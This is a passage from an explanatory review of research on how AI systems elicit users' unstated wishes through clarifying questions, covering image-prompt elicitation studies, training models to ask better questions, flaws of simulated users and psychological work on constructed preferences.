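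Telling agents which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through the work. Agents told after 90 percent of the work solved 25 percent of tasks, fewer than the 33 percent solved by agents that were never told. Some of these results rest on few tasks, and the agents are now about a year old, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent that has built a report on calendar quarters has to start again if the user meant fiscal quarters. Gulati and colleagues estimate the waste from late information by counting the earlier steps that an agent with full instructions would not have taken. This waste grew steadily with the delay.

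A draft can also change what the user ends up with, even if it is easy to edit. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to write texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. For half of the texts, a language model wrote a draft from the participant's notes and the participant edited it. Editing made the drafts sound more like the participants, but the finished texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided. They also resembled one another more than the unaided texts did.

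The participants felt the edited texts represented their style as well as their own writing did, so they would have had little reason to correct them further, and a system that learns from corrections would have treated the style as correct. Asking about content beforehand doesn't solve this, because the participants had already supplied the content in their notes. Asking for a sample of each person's writing before producing the draft might have brought the style closer, but Baumler and colleagues didn't try this.

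## How far questions bring the output closer to what the user pictured

Baumler and colleagues could compare the edited drafts with each person's unaided writing, but tests of whether questions help usually have no such standard. Only Sarah can see the icon she has in mind, and she may not see it clearly, so nobody can check directly whether her answers brought the output closer to it. Researchers instead measure how similar the output is to a reference image, how well the system predicts what the user later decides, or how the user rates the result.

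### What the measures miss

A researcher who can't see what a user has pictured can instead give the user a picture to aim for. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) showed people pictures that an image model had produced and asked them to reproduce each one by prompting the same model. The model had already made the picture, so a failure couldn't mean that it was incapable of making it. A disappointing icon can have two causes. The model may be unable to draw what Sarah wants, which Vafa and colleagues call the producibility gap. Or the model may be able to draw it, but Sarah can't find a way to get it, which they call the steerability gap. Questions can reduce only the steerability gap.

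Across ten models and 554 goal pictures, other people rated 60 percent of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Vafa and colleagues also generated edits of each person's first prompt without using the goal picture, and the same number of these edits achieved more than half of the person's improvement. Much of the apparent effect of steering therefore comes from having several tries. Newer models presumably follow prompts better, but extra tries affect any test in which one group sees more pictures than another.

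A goal picture also settles details that Sarah's idea leaves open. She might accept any of several greens, but a similarity score falls whenever the green differs from the one in the reference. Using the score means treating every detail as underexpressed, as if the user had decided it but not said so. If a detail is indeterminate, the user hasn't decided it, so her idea contains no version of it to compare with the output.

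In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) had to use different measures for two tasks. When participants copied a picture, a program scored how similar the result was to the original. When participants designed a logo from a short brief, there was no original, so a language model compared pairs of logos and picked the one that better met the brief. These comparisons rank logos by quality but don't show whether participants got the logos they had imagined.

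Researchers can avoid inventing a goal for the user by testing how well a system predicts a real person's later decisions. The system questions the person, who then judges some new cases, and the system is scored on how well it predicted those judgements. This measures what the system has learned about the person, but not what it can make. A system might predict perfectly which icons Sarah would reject and still draw a poor one. The test also suits recurring preferences, such as which articles someone likes to read, better than a one-off request like the icon for Saturday's walk.

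Only the user's own rating comes from the person who had the picture in mind, but people judge by what they have seen so far. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked people to describe their taste in articles and rate how well the description covered it. The average rating was 5.3 out of 7, but it fell to 3.9 after the same people had judged some actual articles. For descriptions of people's views on a moral question, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Someone who rates a picture without having seen the alternatives may overrate it in the same way.

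### Predicting what people decide

Li and colleagues tested a method called generative active task elicitation, which predates the image systems described earlier. They gave the language model GPT-4 a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and instructed it to write the most informative next question. GPT-4 did this without a selection rule or an entropy calculation. The researchers tried three forms of question. In the first, GPT-4 made up examples for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. In the second, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoyed reading about health. In the third, it asked open-ended questions, such as what hobbies the person had and why they liked them.

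The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which left them less room to pick out favourable results afterwards. Each of the 388 participants used one method for up to five minutes: 86 wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, 80 judged made-up examples, 80 answered yes-or-no questions, 81 answered open-ended questions and 61 labelled real articles from a large collection. Participants then judged new cases in one of three areas. They decided whether they would read each of 16 articles, whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in each of 28 situations, or whether each of 54 strings looked like a valid email address. People disagreed a good deal about these cases, so there was something to learn by asking. The average entropy of their answers was 0.77 bits, where an even split would give 1 bit.

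GPT-4 read each person's conversation or paragraph and estimated the probability that the person would say "yes" to each case. The score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so an estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The main measure adds up the improvement in this score over the five minutes, so methods score higher if they are quick as well as accurate.

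By this measure, open-ended questions beat written descriptions by a statistically significant margin for articles and email addresses, but only matched them on the moral question. Yes-or-no questions beat written descriptions in all three areas, though their lead on the moral question could have been chance. In the 2023 version of the paper, the questioning methods beat written descriptions in seven of the ten comparisons, or six of ten when the researchers used only the final score and ignored speed.

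In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues added details that weaken the result somewhat. After the full five minutes, the questioning methods were still generally ahead, but often not by a significant margin. Much of their advantage was therefore that they got useful information sooner. Questions may add little for someone willing to write for five minutes.

The email result is partly due to the poor performance of the written descriptions, which made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Asking about examples has an advantage here because it would have revealed the contradiction immediately. But email formats are unusually technical, and people may describe their taste in pictures more reliably.

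When the researchers gave the same conversations to a newer model, GPT-4o, open-ended questions kept their lead for articles but fell behind for email addresses. One participant had said that an address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign. GPT-4o predicted that this person would reject "user@domain.edu", which has one, but the person accepted it. The change in ranking shows that the measure depends on the model making the predictions as well as on the questions.

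Questioning could also have changed people's preferences instead of uncovering them, which would make the predictions look better than they should. The researchers found no sign of this, as about the same share of people said yes to each case whether they had answered questions or written a description. This rules out a strong push in one direction, but not changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. Participants generally found the questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and yes-or-no questions and examples tended to be easier.

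Without a selection rule, a model can get stuck on one subject. Mixtral, an open model, tended to do this, although it predicted preferences about as well as GPT-4 overall. After one user mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, it stayed close to the same theme by asking whether running could build resilience in challenging times.

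### Fifty-nine cases with simulated users

Wen and colleagues' selection rule should help with this, because another question about a settled subject would remove little uncertainty. They tested their system, Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, on 59 cases, using language models as simulated users. In 30 everyday cases, such as cartoons and artistic photographs, the simulated user had a target picture. In the other 29, which were professional design tasks such as logos, posters and interiors, it had the detailed prompt that Wen and colleagues had used to generate the reference pictures. Each session allowed up to 15 rounds of questions.

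They compared the system with the bare prompt, with automatic rewriting, and with a language model that chose its own questions without the rule. The table gives each method's average similarity to the reference pictures, measured with DINOv2, an image model that captures what a picture contains, and DreamSim, a measure trained on people's judgements of similarity.

| Cases and measure | Bare prompt | Automatic rewriting | Questions without the rule | Adaptive Prompt Elicitation |
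|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, DINOv2 | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.596 | 0.613 |
| Professional, DreamSim | 0.554 | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.621 |
| Everyday, DINOv2 | 0.664 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.679 |

For the professional tasks, the system improved on the bare prompt by 30 percent as measured by DINOv2 and 12 percent as measured by DreamSim. For the everyday tasks, it improved by about 2 percent. Wen and colleagues suggest that questions help more when the task is complex. The everyday prompts also started from a higher score, so there may have been less left to ask about.

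Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. The model without the rule achieved 88 percent of the full system's gain on DINOv2 and 85 percent on DreamSim, so the rule accounts for roughly an eighth of the gain. The full system was ahead on both measures in only three of the nine kinds of professional task (architecture, interiors and paintings). The model without the rule was ahead on both for business cards, and the other five kinds were split. The rule looks more useful when judged by the number of questions needed, because the full system improved faster in the early rounds. This matters because many real users would stop well before the fifteenth round.

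The confidence intervals make all these comparisons uncertain. On the professional tasks, Wen and colleagues report an average DINOv2 score of 0.471 ± 0.32 for the bare prompt and 0.613 ± 0.14 for the full system. These intervals overlap, as do those for every other pair of methods in the table, so even the largest gain could be due to chance if the intervals are correctly labeled. However, if scores lie between 0 and 1, a 95 percent confidence interval for an average over 29 cases can't be wider than about ±0.19, so the published figures may instead describe the spread of individual scores. Every method was also tested on the same cases, so comparing the methods case by case would be more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap.

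The intervals for individual kinds of task are much narrower, and some of the gains are clear. DINOv2 scores rose from 0.362 ± 0.04 to 0.671 ± 0.07 for interiors, from 0.319 ± 0.06 to 0.586 ± 0.03 for posters, and from 0.396 ± 0.03 to 0.631 ± 0.06 for logos. Scores for business cards rose only from 0.474 to 0.499, with overlapping intervals, and scores for tickets fell slightly. Wen and colleagues note that the image model was bad at drawing legible text, which no question about a ticket could fix. There were only about three cases of each kind, though, so even the narrow intervals are little evidence of how the system would do on other logos or rooms.

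Automatic rewriting improved the average scores only a little, as one would expect of a method that has only the original request. But it did surprisingly well on interiors, raising the DINOv2 score from 0.362 to 0.619 without asking anything. A reasonable guess about how people furnish rooms may already be close to what the user pictured.

Jahani and colleagues tested prompt rewriting on people who didn't know that a language model was altering their prompts. When participants were copying a picture, rewriting removed 58 percent of the benefit of having a better image model, apparently because it added details that weren't in the original. It made no significant difference for those designing logos. This fits the distinction between kinds of open detail, since extra details are harmless when many outputs would do but interfere when the user wants something exact.

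The questions helped less on another measure, which uses a model that answers questions about images to estimate whether a picture shows what a text describes. On the professional tasks, the score barely moved, from 0.675 for the bare prompt to 0.678 for the full system. The pictures came to resemble the references more but matched the text hardly any better. On the everyday cases, the score rose from 0.891 to 0.904. Bare prompts for the same scenes scored only 0.35 on the measure Hahn and colleagues used, so percentage gains from the two papers aren't comparable.

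Tests with simulated users add further doubt, because simulated users always have a definite goal. Li and colleagues compared simulated people with real ones in their own experiment. Methods that did better with simulated people generally also did better with real people for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral question. Simulated people may or may not be a good guide to real people's taste in pictures.

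### A study with 128 people

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on people with their own goals. Each of 128 participants got one of eight tasks, such as designing a poster for a celebration or an icon for an app, and decided what to make. Half wrote and revised prompts by hand, and half used Adaptive Prompt Elicitation. Both groups had up to 15 minutes and could stop once they were satisfied. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate the system they had used on the three gaps described by Subramonyam and colleagues and on how well it helped them imagine possible images.

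| Average per participant | Prompts by hand | Adaptive Prompt Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (higher is better) | 4.45 | 5.48 |
| Instruction gap (higher is better) | 5.09 | 5.85 |
| Intentionality gap (higher is better) | 3.88 | 4.91 |
| Help with imagining images | 4.81 | 5.59 |
| Sum of the four ratings | 18.23 | 21.84 |
| Image generations | 8.06 | 4.88 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The sum, which Wen and colleagues call alignment, was 19.8 percent higher with the system, or about 0.9 points on each seven-point scale. That is a substantial difference between two tools, but it doesn't quite measure how close the pictures came to what people had imagined. Most of the eight statements that participants rated were about help from the system. For example, a tool that asks questions will tend to do well on "The system helped me clarify what I wanted from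 the image" whatever the final picture looks like. Only one statement mentioned an image that "did not match what I had aimed for", and it also covered whether the system had led the participant away from their goal.

The comments are more direct evidence. Several people who used the system wrote that the result was close to what they had imagined, while people who wrote their own prompts complained that the model ignored parts of what they wrote. One of them asked for a blue sports car and spent ten attempts trying to remove orange stripes. But a few users of the system also reported wrong colours and small errors.

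Experience with image generators seemed to matter less when the system asked questions. Among people who wrote their own prompts, frequent users averaged a total of 19.73 and others 17.56. With Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, the averages were 21.80 and 21.86. We would expect this if questions replace knowledge of how to write prompts. However, the groups were small, and the system's benefit did not differ significantly with experience.

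The system's users needed 39.5 percent fewer image generations to get a satisfactory picture, but they also answered between ten and eleven questions each, on average. The researchers found no significant difference in workload on a standard questionnaire covering mental demand, effort, frustration and three other aspects. They had chosen the number of participants to detect a moderate difference, so they could easily have missed a small one. Participants rated only 53 percent of the questions useful, and some wanted to skip questions. This suggests that a shorter list might have worked about as well, although a question not rated useful may still have ruled something out.

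The study can't show which part of the system helped, because people who wrote their own prompts had none of its features. The other group had questions, pictures of the possible answers, an editable list of their choices, and automatic rewriting that turned the list into a final prompt. Any of these could have raised the ratings. The questions may have reminded people of details they had forgotten, or revealed preferences they hadn't known about. The pictures made answering easier and also showed them many more images, which the results from Vafa and colleagues suggest could help by itself. The list let them correct a misunderstanding without starting again.

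The benchmark tests show that questions add something to rewriting, at least for simulated users, but they don't separate the effect of the questions from that of the pictures. Vafa and colleagues found that pictures can help a lot without questions. In a second study, people who wrote one prompt and then chose among suggested images improved more than twice as much as people who kept rewriting their prompts. The suggestions came from a program trained on simulated users, so they were better than random variations.

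To separate the effects, a study would need at least three more groups: one that gets only automatic rewriting, one that answers the same questions in words, and one that edits the list without being asked any questions. Each person could also rate a shuffled set of final pictures, some from their own session and some made by other methods from the same request. The ratings would then depend less on how pleasant the tool was to use.

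## Training models to ask better questions

The image systems described so far ask questions because their developers built a procedure that makes them ask. Without such a procedure, language models rarely ask questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked important information. They then built a benchmark from real requests to measure how often models ask before answering and how much information their questions obtain.

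Each test case starts from a complete request, such as to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. One shortened version conceals the task by replacing "summarize" with "work on" but keeps the other details. Another, "Help me work on this article", keeps little more than the topic. A simulated user has the complete request and reveals a missing piece only when the model asks about it.

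Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in 0.8 to 8.8 percent of cases when the task was concealed, and in 1.2 to 10.8 percent when only the topic was left. Larger models didn't consistently ask more often. On the shortest requests, the models that asked brought out 0.21 to 0.80 missing pieces per question on average. Some of these averages come from very few conversations, since 1.2 percent of 250 cases is three. Their developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

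The benchmark probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. If a model answers and then adds a question, this counts as a failure to ask. One of the shortened requests is "Palo Alto Japanese food", from a user who needs a private room for a business dinner at about $120 a person. A list of restaurants at several prices, followed by a question about the occasion, would be a sensible reply, but it would fail. Two human annotators thought that nearly all of the shortened requests called for a question, but they could see the complete requests, which makes the gaps hard to overlook.

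Even so, the models could evidently ask more than they did. When Zhang and colleagues told one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, that it could ask a question if necessary, it asked in 38 percent of the cases with a concealed task, up from 1.6 percent.

### Why models answer at once

In much of the final stage of a language model's training, people or other models compare two replies to the same request, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. This puts questions at a disadvantage, because each reply is judged without the conversation that would follow it. If Sarah asks for an icon and the model replies with a question, a rater who sees only that reply has no icon to judge, even if Sarah's answer would lead to a better icon than a guess would.

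*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models ask fewer follow-up questions after this kind of training. Its own method scores whole conversations. GPT-4 reads a task and the profile of an invented person, and writes an ideal reply for that person. A smaller model sees only the task. It holds ten practice conversations with a model that plays the person, asking up to three questions in each. The researchers keep the conversation that makes the ideal reply most probable and train the smaller model on it. After two rounds, the trained model's replies were preferred to the original model's in 72 percent of tasks.

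A model trained only to ask questions may forget how to answer and keep asking indefinitely, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained their model on the replies it gave after the best conversations. They also found that the ideal reply became more probable even when someone other than the user answered the questions, though much less than when the user did. Some of the information the questions brought out was therefore useful for almost anyone.

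*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the approach to all replies, not just questions. It simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards replies that lead to better conversations. A model trained this way can still ask few questions. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, one asked in only 3.2 percent of cases with a concealed task and 4.4 percent of those with only a topic. They note that its training focused on tasks such as editing documents, programming and mathematics, where the user's request may have contained most of what the model needed.

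### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

An ideal reply written by GPT-4 is only one of many that might satisfy the user. M R and colleagues start from a complete description instead and remove parts of it, so they know exactly what information is missing. Their method has five steps:

1. They take a detailed description that a person wrote of a photograph. A language model splits it into separate details and gives each one a weight for its importance and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the caution sign weathered?"
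2. They hide between 1 and 15 details, picking important ones more often.
3. A language model rewrites the remaining details as a request of one to three sentences.
4. The assistant, a small language model called Qwen3-8B, asks one question for each hidden detail. Another model plays the user. It has the full description but should answer only what the assistant asks, with one detail at a time. If the description doesn't contain the answer, it says it has no preference.
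5. The assistant writes a description for the image model, and a judge model checks it for the hidden details. The reward is the share of them that it contains.

One of their requests describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a tall, dark pole, with two birds on a light pole in the corner. It leaves out eight details: the sign is weathered, it has a black outline, it shows a black horse and buggy, the horse and buggy face right, the sky is blue, there is a tree, the light pole extends to the left, and the birds sit apart.

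In an invented conversation about this request, the assistant asks what the sign shows, and the user mentions a horse and buggy facing right, which counts as two details. Questions about the background, the plants and the birds reveal three more: the blue sky, the tree and the distance between the birds. The assistant then asks about the season, the colour of the light pole and any lettering on the sign, but the user has no preference about these. When the assistant's eighth question asks whether there is anything else to know, the user only asks it to be more specific. If the final description includes everything the user said, it contains five of the eight hidden details and earns a reward of 0.625.

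During training, the assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the average. If the average is 0.40, the attempt described above scores 0.225 higher than average, and an attempt that recovers only two details scores 0.15 lower. Training makes the questions and descriptions in the better attempts more likely. If every attempt includes a blue sky without asking about it, all the rewards rise equally, so the assistant gets no extra credit for an easy guess.

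The reward counts all hidden details equally, even though the first step assigned them weights. With the weights, the invented conversation would score 0.63 instead of 0.625. M R and colleagues likewise found that weighting the details made almost no difference, and both versions ranked their assistants in the same order. The reward approximates the questions' total value of information if the share of recovered details is a fair measure of utility.

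### More details from the same number of questions

M R and colleagues trained the assistant on 290 requests and tested it on 78 others. With a simulated user who answered every question, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7 percent of the hidden details and the trained one recovered 78.2 percent. Without asking questions, they recovered 14.8 and 13.6 percent, so training improved how much the assistant learned by asking but not how well it guessed. The untrained assistant asked eight or nine questions per request on average, but they raised its recovery by only 13 percentage points, or roughly one detail.

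A high score could also mean that the assistant had found a way to make the simulated user reveal too much. To check this, M R and colleagues had a language model review 667 of the user's answers. It found that 31 percent of the answers contained two or more hidden details, although the user was supposed to reveal only one at a time. But the user had volunteered only 1 percent of the details it revealed. The assistant had asked specifically for 18 percent and had asked about the general topic of the other 81 percent, for example by asking what a sign shows.

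This is reasonable evidence against a trick, but it also shows that the reward encourages the assistant to make each question cover as much as possible. The assistant can ask only a limited number of questions, and its score doesn't depend on how long they are or how much effort they take to answer.

M R and colleagues also trained a version with an impatient user, who could stop answering at any point. They expected this version to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But when they tested both versions with impatient users, the version trained with the impatient user recovered 65.9 percent of the details, while the one trained with the patient user recovered 69.1 percent.

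### Knowing when to stop

In another test, the assistants decided after each answer whether to ask again, and could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. The trained assistants stopped too early. Depending on the version and the user, they averaged 0.45 to 4.78 fewer answers than when the number of questions was fixed, and recovered 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points less.

A likely reason is that they had never practised this decision, since the number of questions was fixed throughout their training. Practising it with the same reward might cause the opposite problem. The reward doesn't penalize questions, so an assistant could only gain by continuing to ask.

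Before training begins in Zhang and colleagues' method, a strong language model maps out possible conversations for each request and proposes several questions at each point. A question gains points for the missing information it draws out immediately and for the quality of the final answers that can follow it, and loses points for each further turn. The model being trained learns to favour the highest-scoring questions at each point. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B asked a question before and after this training, in percent.

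| Version | Task concealed | Only the topic left | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Told that it may ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Trained | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

The version that was only told it could ask questions did so about as often when no information was missing as when some was. The instruction made it ask more often but no better at noticing gaps, whereas the trained version could tell when information was missing.

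Part of this skill may be specific to the benchmark, because Zhang and colleagues shortened the training and test requests in the same way. On AmbigQA, a separate set of factual questions, the trained model asked about 16.3 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1 percent before training but far below 90 percent.

### A study with 76 people

M R and colleagues then compared their trained assistant with the untrained one in a preregistered study. Each of 76 participants tried to recreate six photographs, three with each assistant. For each photograph, they wrote a prompt, answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15, and saw the generated picture only at the end. They had been told that a bonus depended on how closely the picture matched the photograph.

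| Average per photograph | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one generated from the participant's first prompt, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large, a statistically significant difference, but both gains were small. This may be because the participants had already written a lot. Their first prompts had a median length of 74 words, so they left out much less than Sarah's "an app icon for hiking".

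The researchers found that the trained assistant's questions were 21 words longer on average than the untrained assistant's, and people's answers were 17 words longer, after adjusting for differences between photographs and the number of answers. In a typical question, the trained assistant asked what details to include for the buildings, while the untrained assistant might ask what colour the lanterns were. The untrained assistant also asked more yes-or-no questions, and people hedged more when answering it.

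M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner with the trained assistant because they felt they had said enough. Its questions may instead have been more tiring. Someone who has to describe a building must decide what to mention, and questions about single features were supposed to remove that work. The better results fit the first explanation, but the study didn't measure how demanding people found the questions, so both may be true. People saved time by giving fewer answers, since rounds with the same number of answers took about equally long with either assistant.

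The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions. It was not significant when they answered none or one, which is what we would expect if the advantage came from the conversation.

### What the photograph hides

In this study, as in other tests with a goal picture, nearly every open detail counted as underexpressed, because the participants could look at the photograph whenever the assistant asked a question.

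The training rests on the same assumption. A hidden detail counts as something the user wants because someone once mentioned it when describing a photograph. A person who asks for a caution sign may not care whether the birds on a nearby pole are sitting apart, but the assistant gets the same reward for finding this out as for finding out about the horse and buggy. It therefore can't learn that some details are better left to the system.

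The simulated user said it had no preference in 15 percent of its answers to the trained assistant. But this meant only that the description lacked the information, and the assistant lost nothing except one of its questions. The researchers could teach an assistant not to ask about details the user has left open by marking such details and subtracting points for questions about them. M R and colleagues acknowledge that real users may accept some variation, change their minds, or want the assistant to decide, and that the results may not extend to these cases.

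### What simulated users get wrong

Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in similar styles, and showed too little frustration or ambiguity. As a result, AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

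The error can go in either direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested agents on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The agents' success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Researchers therefore can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

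These errors may matter more in training, because the assistant adapts to them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

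In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51 percent of comparisons with the original assistant, so the training made no measurable difference. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58 percent. On a benchmark of real requests, the two trained assistants differed most in creative writing and did not differ significantly in mathematics and programming. Larger role-playing models didn't produce better assistants, so this problem may not disappear as language models improve.

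M R and colleagues also used a role-playing model as their simulated user, but their assistant still improved with real people, probably because the role was so narrow. The simulated user only had to report what a description said, and the participants only had to report what a photograph showed. The study is good evidence that the training carries over from simulated users to real people who are describing something fixed, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to someone like Sarah, who has to work out what she wants.

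Even in this narrow role, the simulated users' patience was unrealistic. The simulation randomly chose how many questions an impatient user would answer, regardless of how the conversation was going. Real people answered fewer questions from the assistant that asked better ones. M R and colleagues propose making a simulated user's patience depend on how much important information the user has yet to convey.

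### Other ways to reward a question

M R and colleagues reward the assistant at the end of the conversation, based on what it has learned. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards each question separately, before the user answers it. The method is for agents that may spend half an hour searching the web and writing a report, so a misunderstanding wastes a lot of work. During training, each request comes with a list of hidden intents, such as the perspective the user wants the report to take. The reward depends mainly on how similar in meaning the question is to an intent the agent should ask about next. The agent also earns points for asking only one thing at a time and loses points for repetitive or irrelevant questions.

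This reward is easy to compute, but it measures whether a question sounds right rather than whether the answer helps. Without the penalties, the agent repeated itself and drifted off topic, which lowered its scores on two measures of how well its questions matched the hidden intents from 36 to 13 percent and from 27 to 16 percent.

Asking the user questions beforehand with this method raised the overall score of reports by OpenAI's research agent from 36.6 to 44.9, while the agent's own clarifying questions raised it only to 40.3. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because Luo and colleagues took some of the simulated user's hidden intents from the criteria used to mark the reports, so the user's answers gave the agent some of those criteria. On another benchmark, which uses profiles of real people instead, the same agent's score for fitting the report to the user rose from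 5.29 to 6.10, which is a smaller relative improvement but a more convincing one.

*Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes Nous, a system that asks the user about a scientific diagram before an image model draws it. The reward for each question is the amount of entropy, or uncertainty about the diagram, that the answer removes. This is calculated from how common each feature is in 1,000 published diagrams, so a question about a feature that is the same in nearly all of them earns little.

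Nous doesn't weight features by importance. Sun and colleagues argue that entropy already prioritizes the features that vary most. But a feature can vary a lot without mattering to the user, like the grey of the bootlace in Sarah's icon.

The entropy reward worked better than a reward that counted the features each answer settled. With the counting reward, the system asked questions for about 14 turns instead of 20, and its diagrams won 28 percent of comparisons judged by people, compared with 68 percent with the entropy reward. Sun and colleagues explain that counting encouraged broad questions that settled many unimportant features.

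This result seems to conflict with M R and colleagues' success, since their reward also counts details equally. Two differences may explain the discrepancy. M R and colleagues hid important details more often, so trivial ones made up less of the reward. They also fixed the number of questions during training, so the assistant couldn't finish early after collecting some easy details. However, their assistant developed the same preference for broad questions.

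Sun and colleagues also tested Nous with ten real users. Those who started without a draft took 17.3 turns on average, while those who started with a partial draft took 7.6 and got diagrams of about the same quality. People may accept seventeen questions for a figure in a scientific paper, but few would answer that many for an icon.

A reward can also teach a model whether to ask the user or consult another source. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) builds on Deng and colleagues' reward, which measures how much more predictable an answer makes the user's true goal. It trains one model to write both questions for the user and queries to a separate source of evidence. Questions are rewarded for making the user's goal more predictable, and queries for making the correct next action more predictable. This could help in cases like the earlier one, where an agent asked users to choose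 a year without checking which years the website covered.

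## When the user has not yet decided

A writer who has not settled on a tone can't check the answer to a question about it, the way someone describing a photograph can look at the photograph. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal. She feels it is wrong but can't say why, so she suggests "a unique tone". The model asks what kind, and she can only say that it should be different. The next draft is too emotional for her, and the one after is too distant. Several turns later she realises she wants an essay that reveals something personal but stays restrained.

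The question about tone failed because she had not yet considered the range of possible tones. To answer it, she would have had to imagine several essays, compare them and find a word for the difference. The unsuccessful drafts made this easier by giving her real essays to compare. One was too warm and another too cold, so she could look for a tone between them.

Open questions can still help an undecided user if they are about things she already knows. Li and colleagues' method, for example, had some success with questions about hobbies. A system could likewise ask the essay writer what happened and who will read the essay, then suggest a tone that fits.

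### Three claims about an unspoken want

When people say that a user "will know it when she sees it", they may be making any of three claims.

One possibility is that she already has the preference but lacks the words for it. Sarah's friendly-looking mountain may be an example. If so, she should pick the same mountain regardless of what else the system shows her or in what order.

A weaker claim is that the user would recognise the right option if she saw it. This can be true both of someone who has had a picture in mind for weeks and of someone who sees an option and decides on the spot that she likes it, so if the user recognises an option, we can't tell whether she wanted it beforehand.

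The third claim is that the exchange creates the preference. On this view, nothing about the essay writer made restraint better for her than warmth until she had read the drafts. A different series of drafts could have left her with a different, equally sincere preference.

Researchers can randomly assign many people to different conversations that offer the same options, since they can't have the same conversation twice with the same undecided person. If the conversations only reveal existing preferences, each group should end up with about the same mix of choices. If the groups' choices differ, the conversations changed either what people wanted or how accurately they reported it.

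Asking for general wishes in advance does not avoid the problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people's written wishes for AI helped predict how they ranked its replies. Adding the wishes raised prediction accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, which could be chance. The method measured how similar the wishes were to other text, so a method that interpreted them better might have improved the predictions more. Still, the result fits all three claims better than it fits the idea that people can state what they will like.

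### Preferences that people construct

Psychologists studied this problem long before generative models existed. Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews two decades of their experiments. He begins with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Similarly, people might report existing values with some bias, know their values directly, or construct them while answering. Slovic concludes that the evidence best fits the third possibility.

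Much of the evidence comes from experiments with bets. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of them on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair of bets was:

- **The safer bet:** an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- **The long shot:** a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

One bet gave players an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave them a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets gain 9 chips on average. Players first chose which bet they would rather play, and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

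Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they put a higher price on the long shot about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who chose the safer bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the long shot. Someone with these preferences can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a player values the long shot at 10 chips and the safer bet at 7, but would rather have the safer bet. He could buy the long shot for 10, swap it for the safer bet, sell that for 7, and end up 3 chips poorer.

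This probably happened because the two tasks directed attention to different things. People setting a price seemed to start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough, so the 79-chip prize had a large effect on the price. When people chose between bets, the chances of winning and losing mattered more.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a study to discredit this result, with controls for 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Later experiments did eliminate them, but in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which Sarah doesn't have when she chooses icons.

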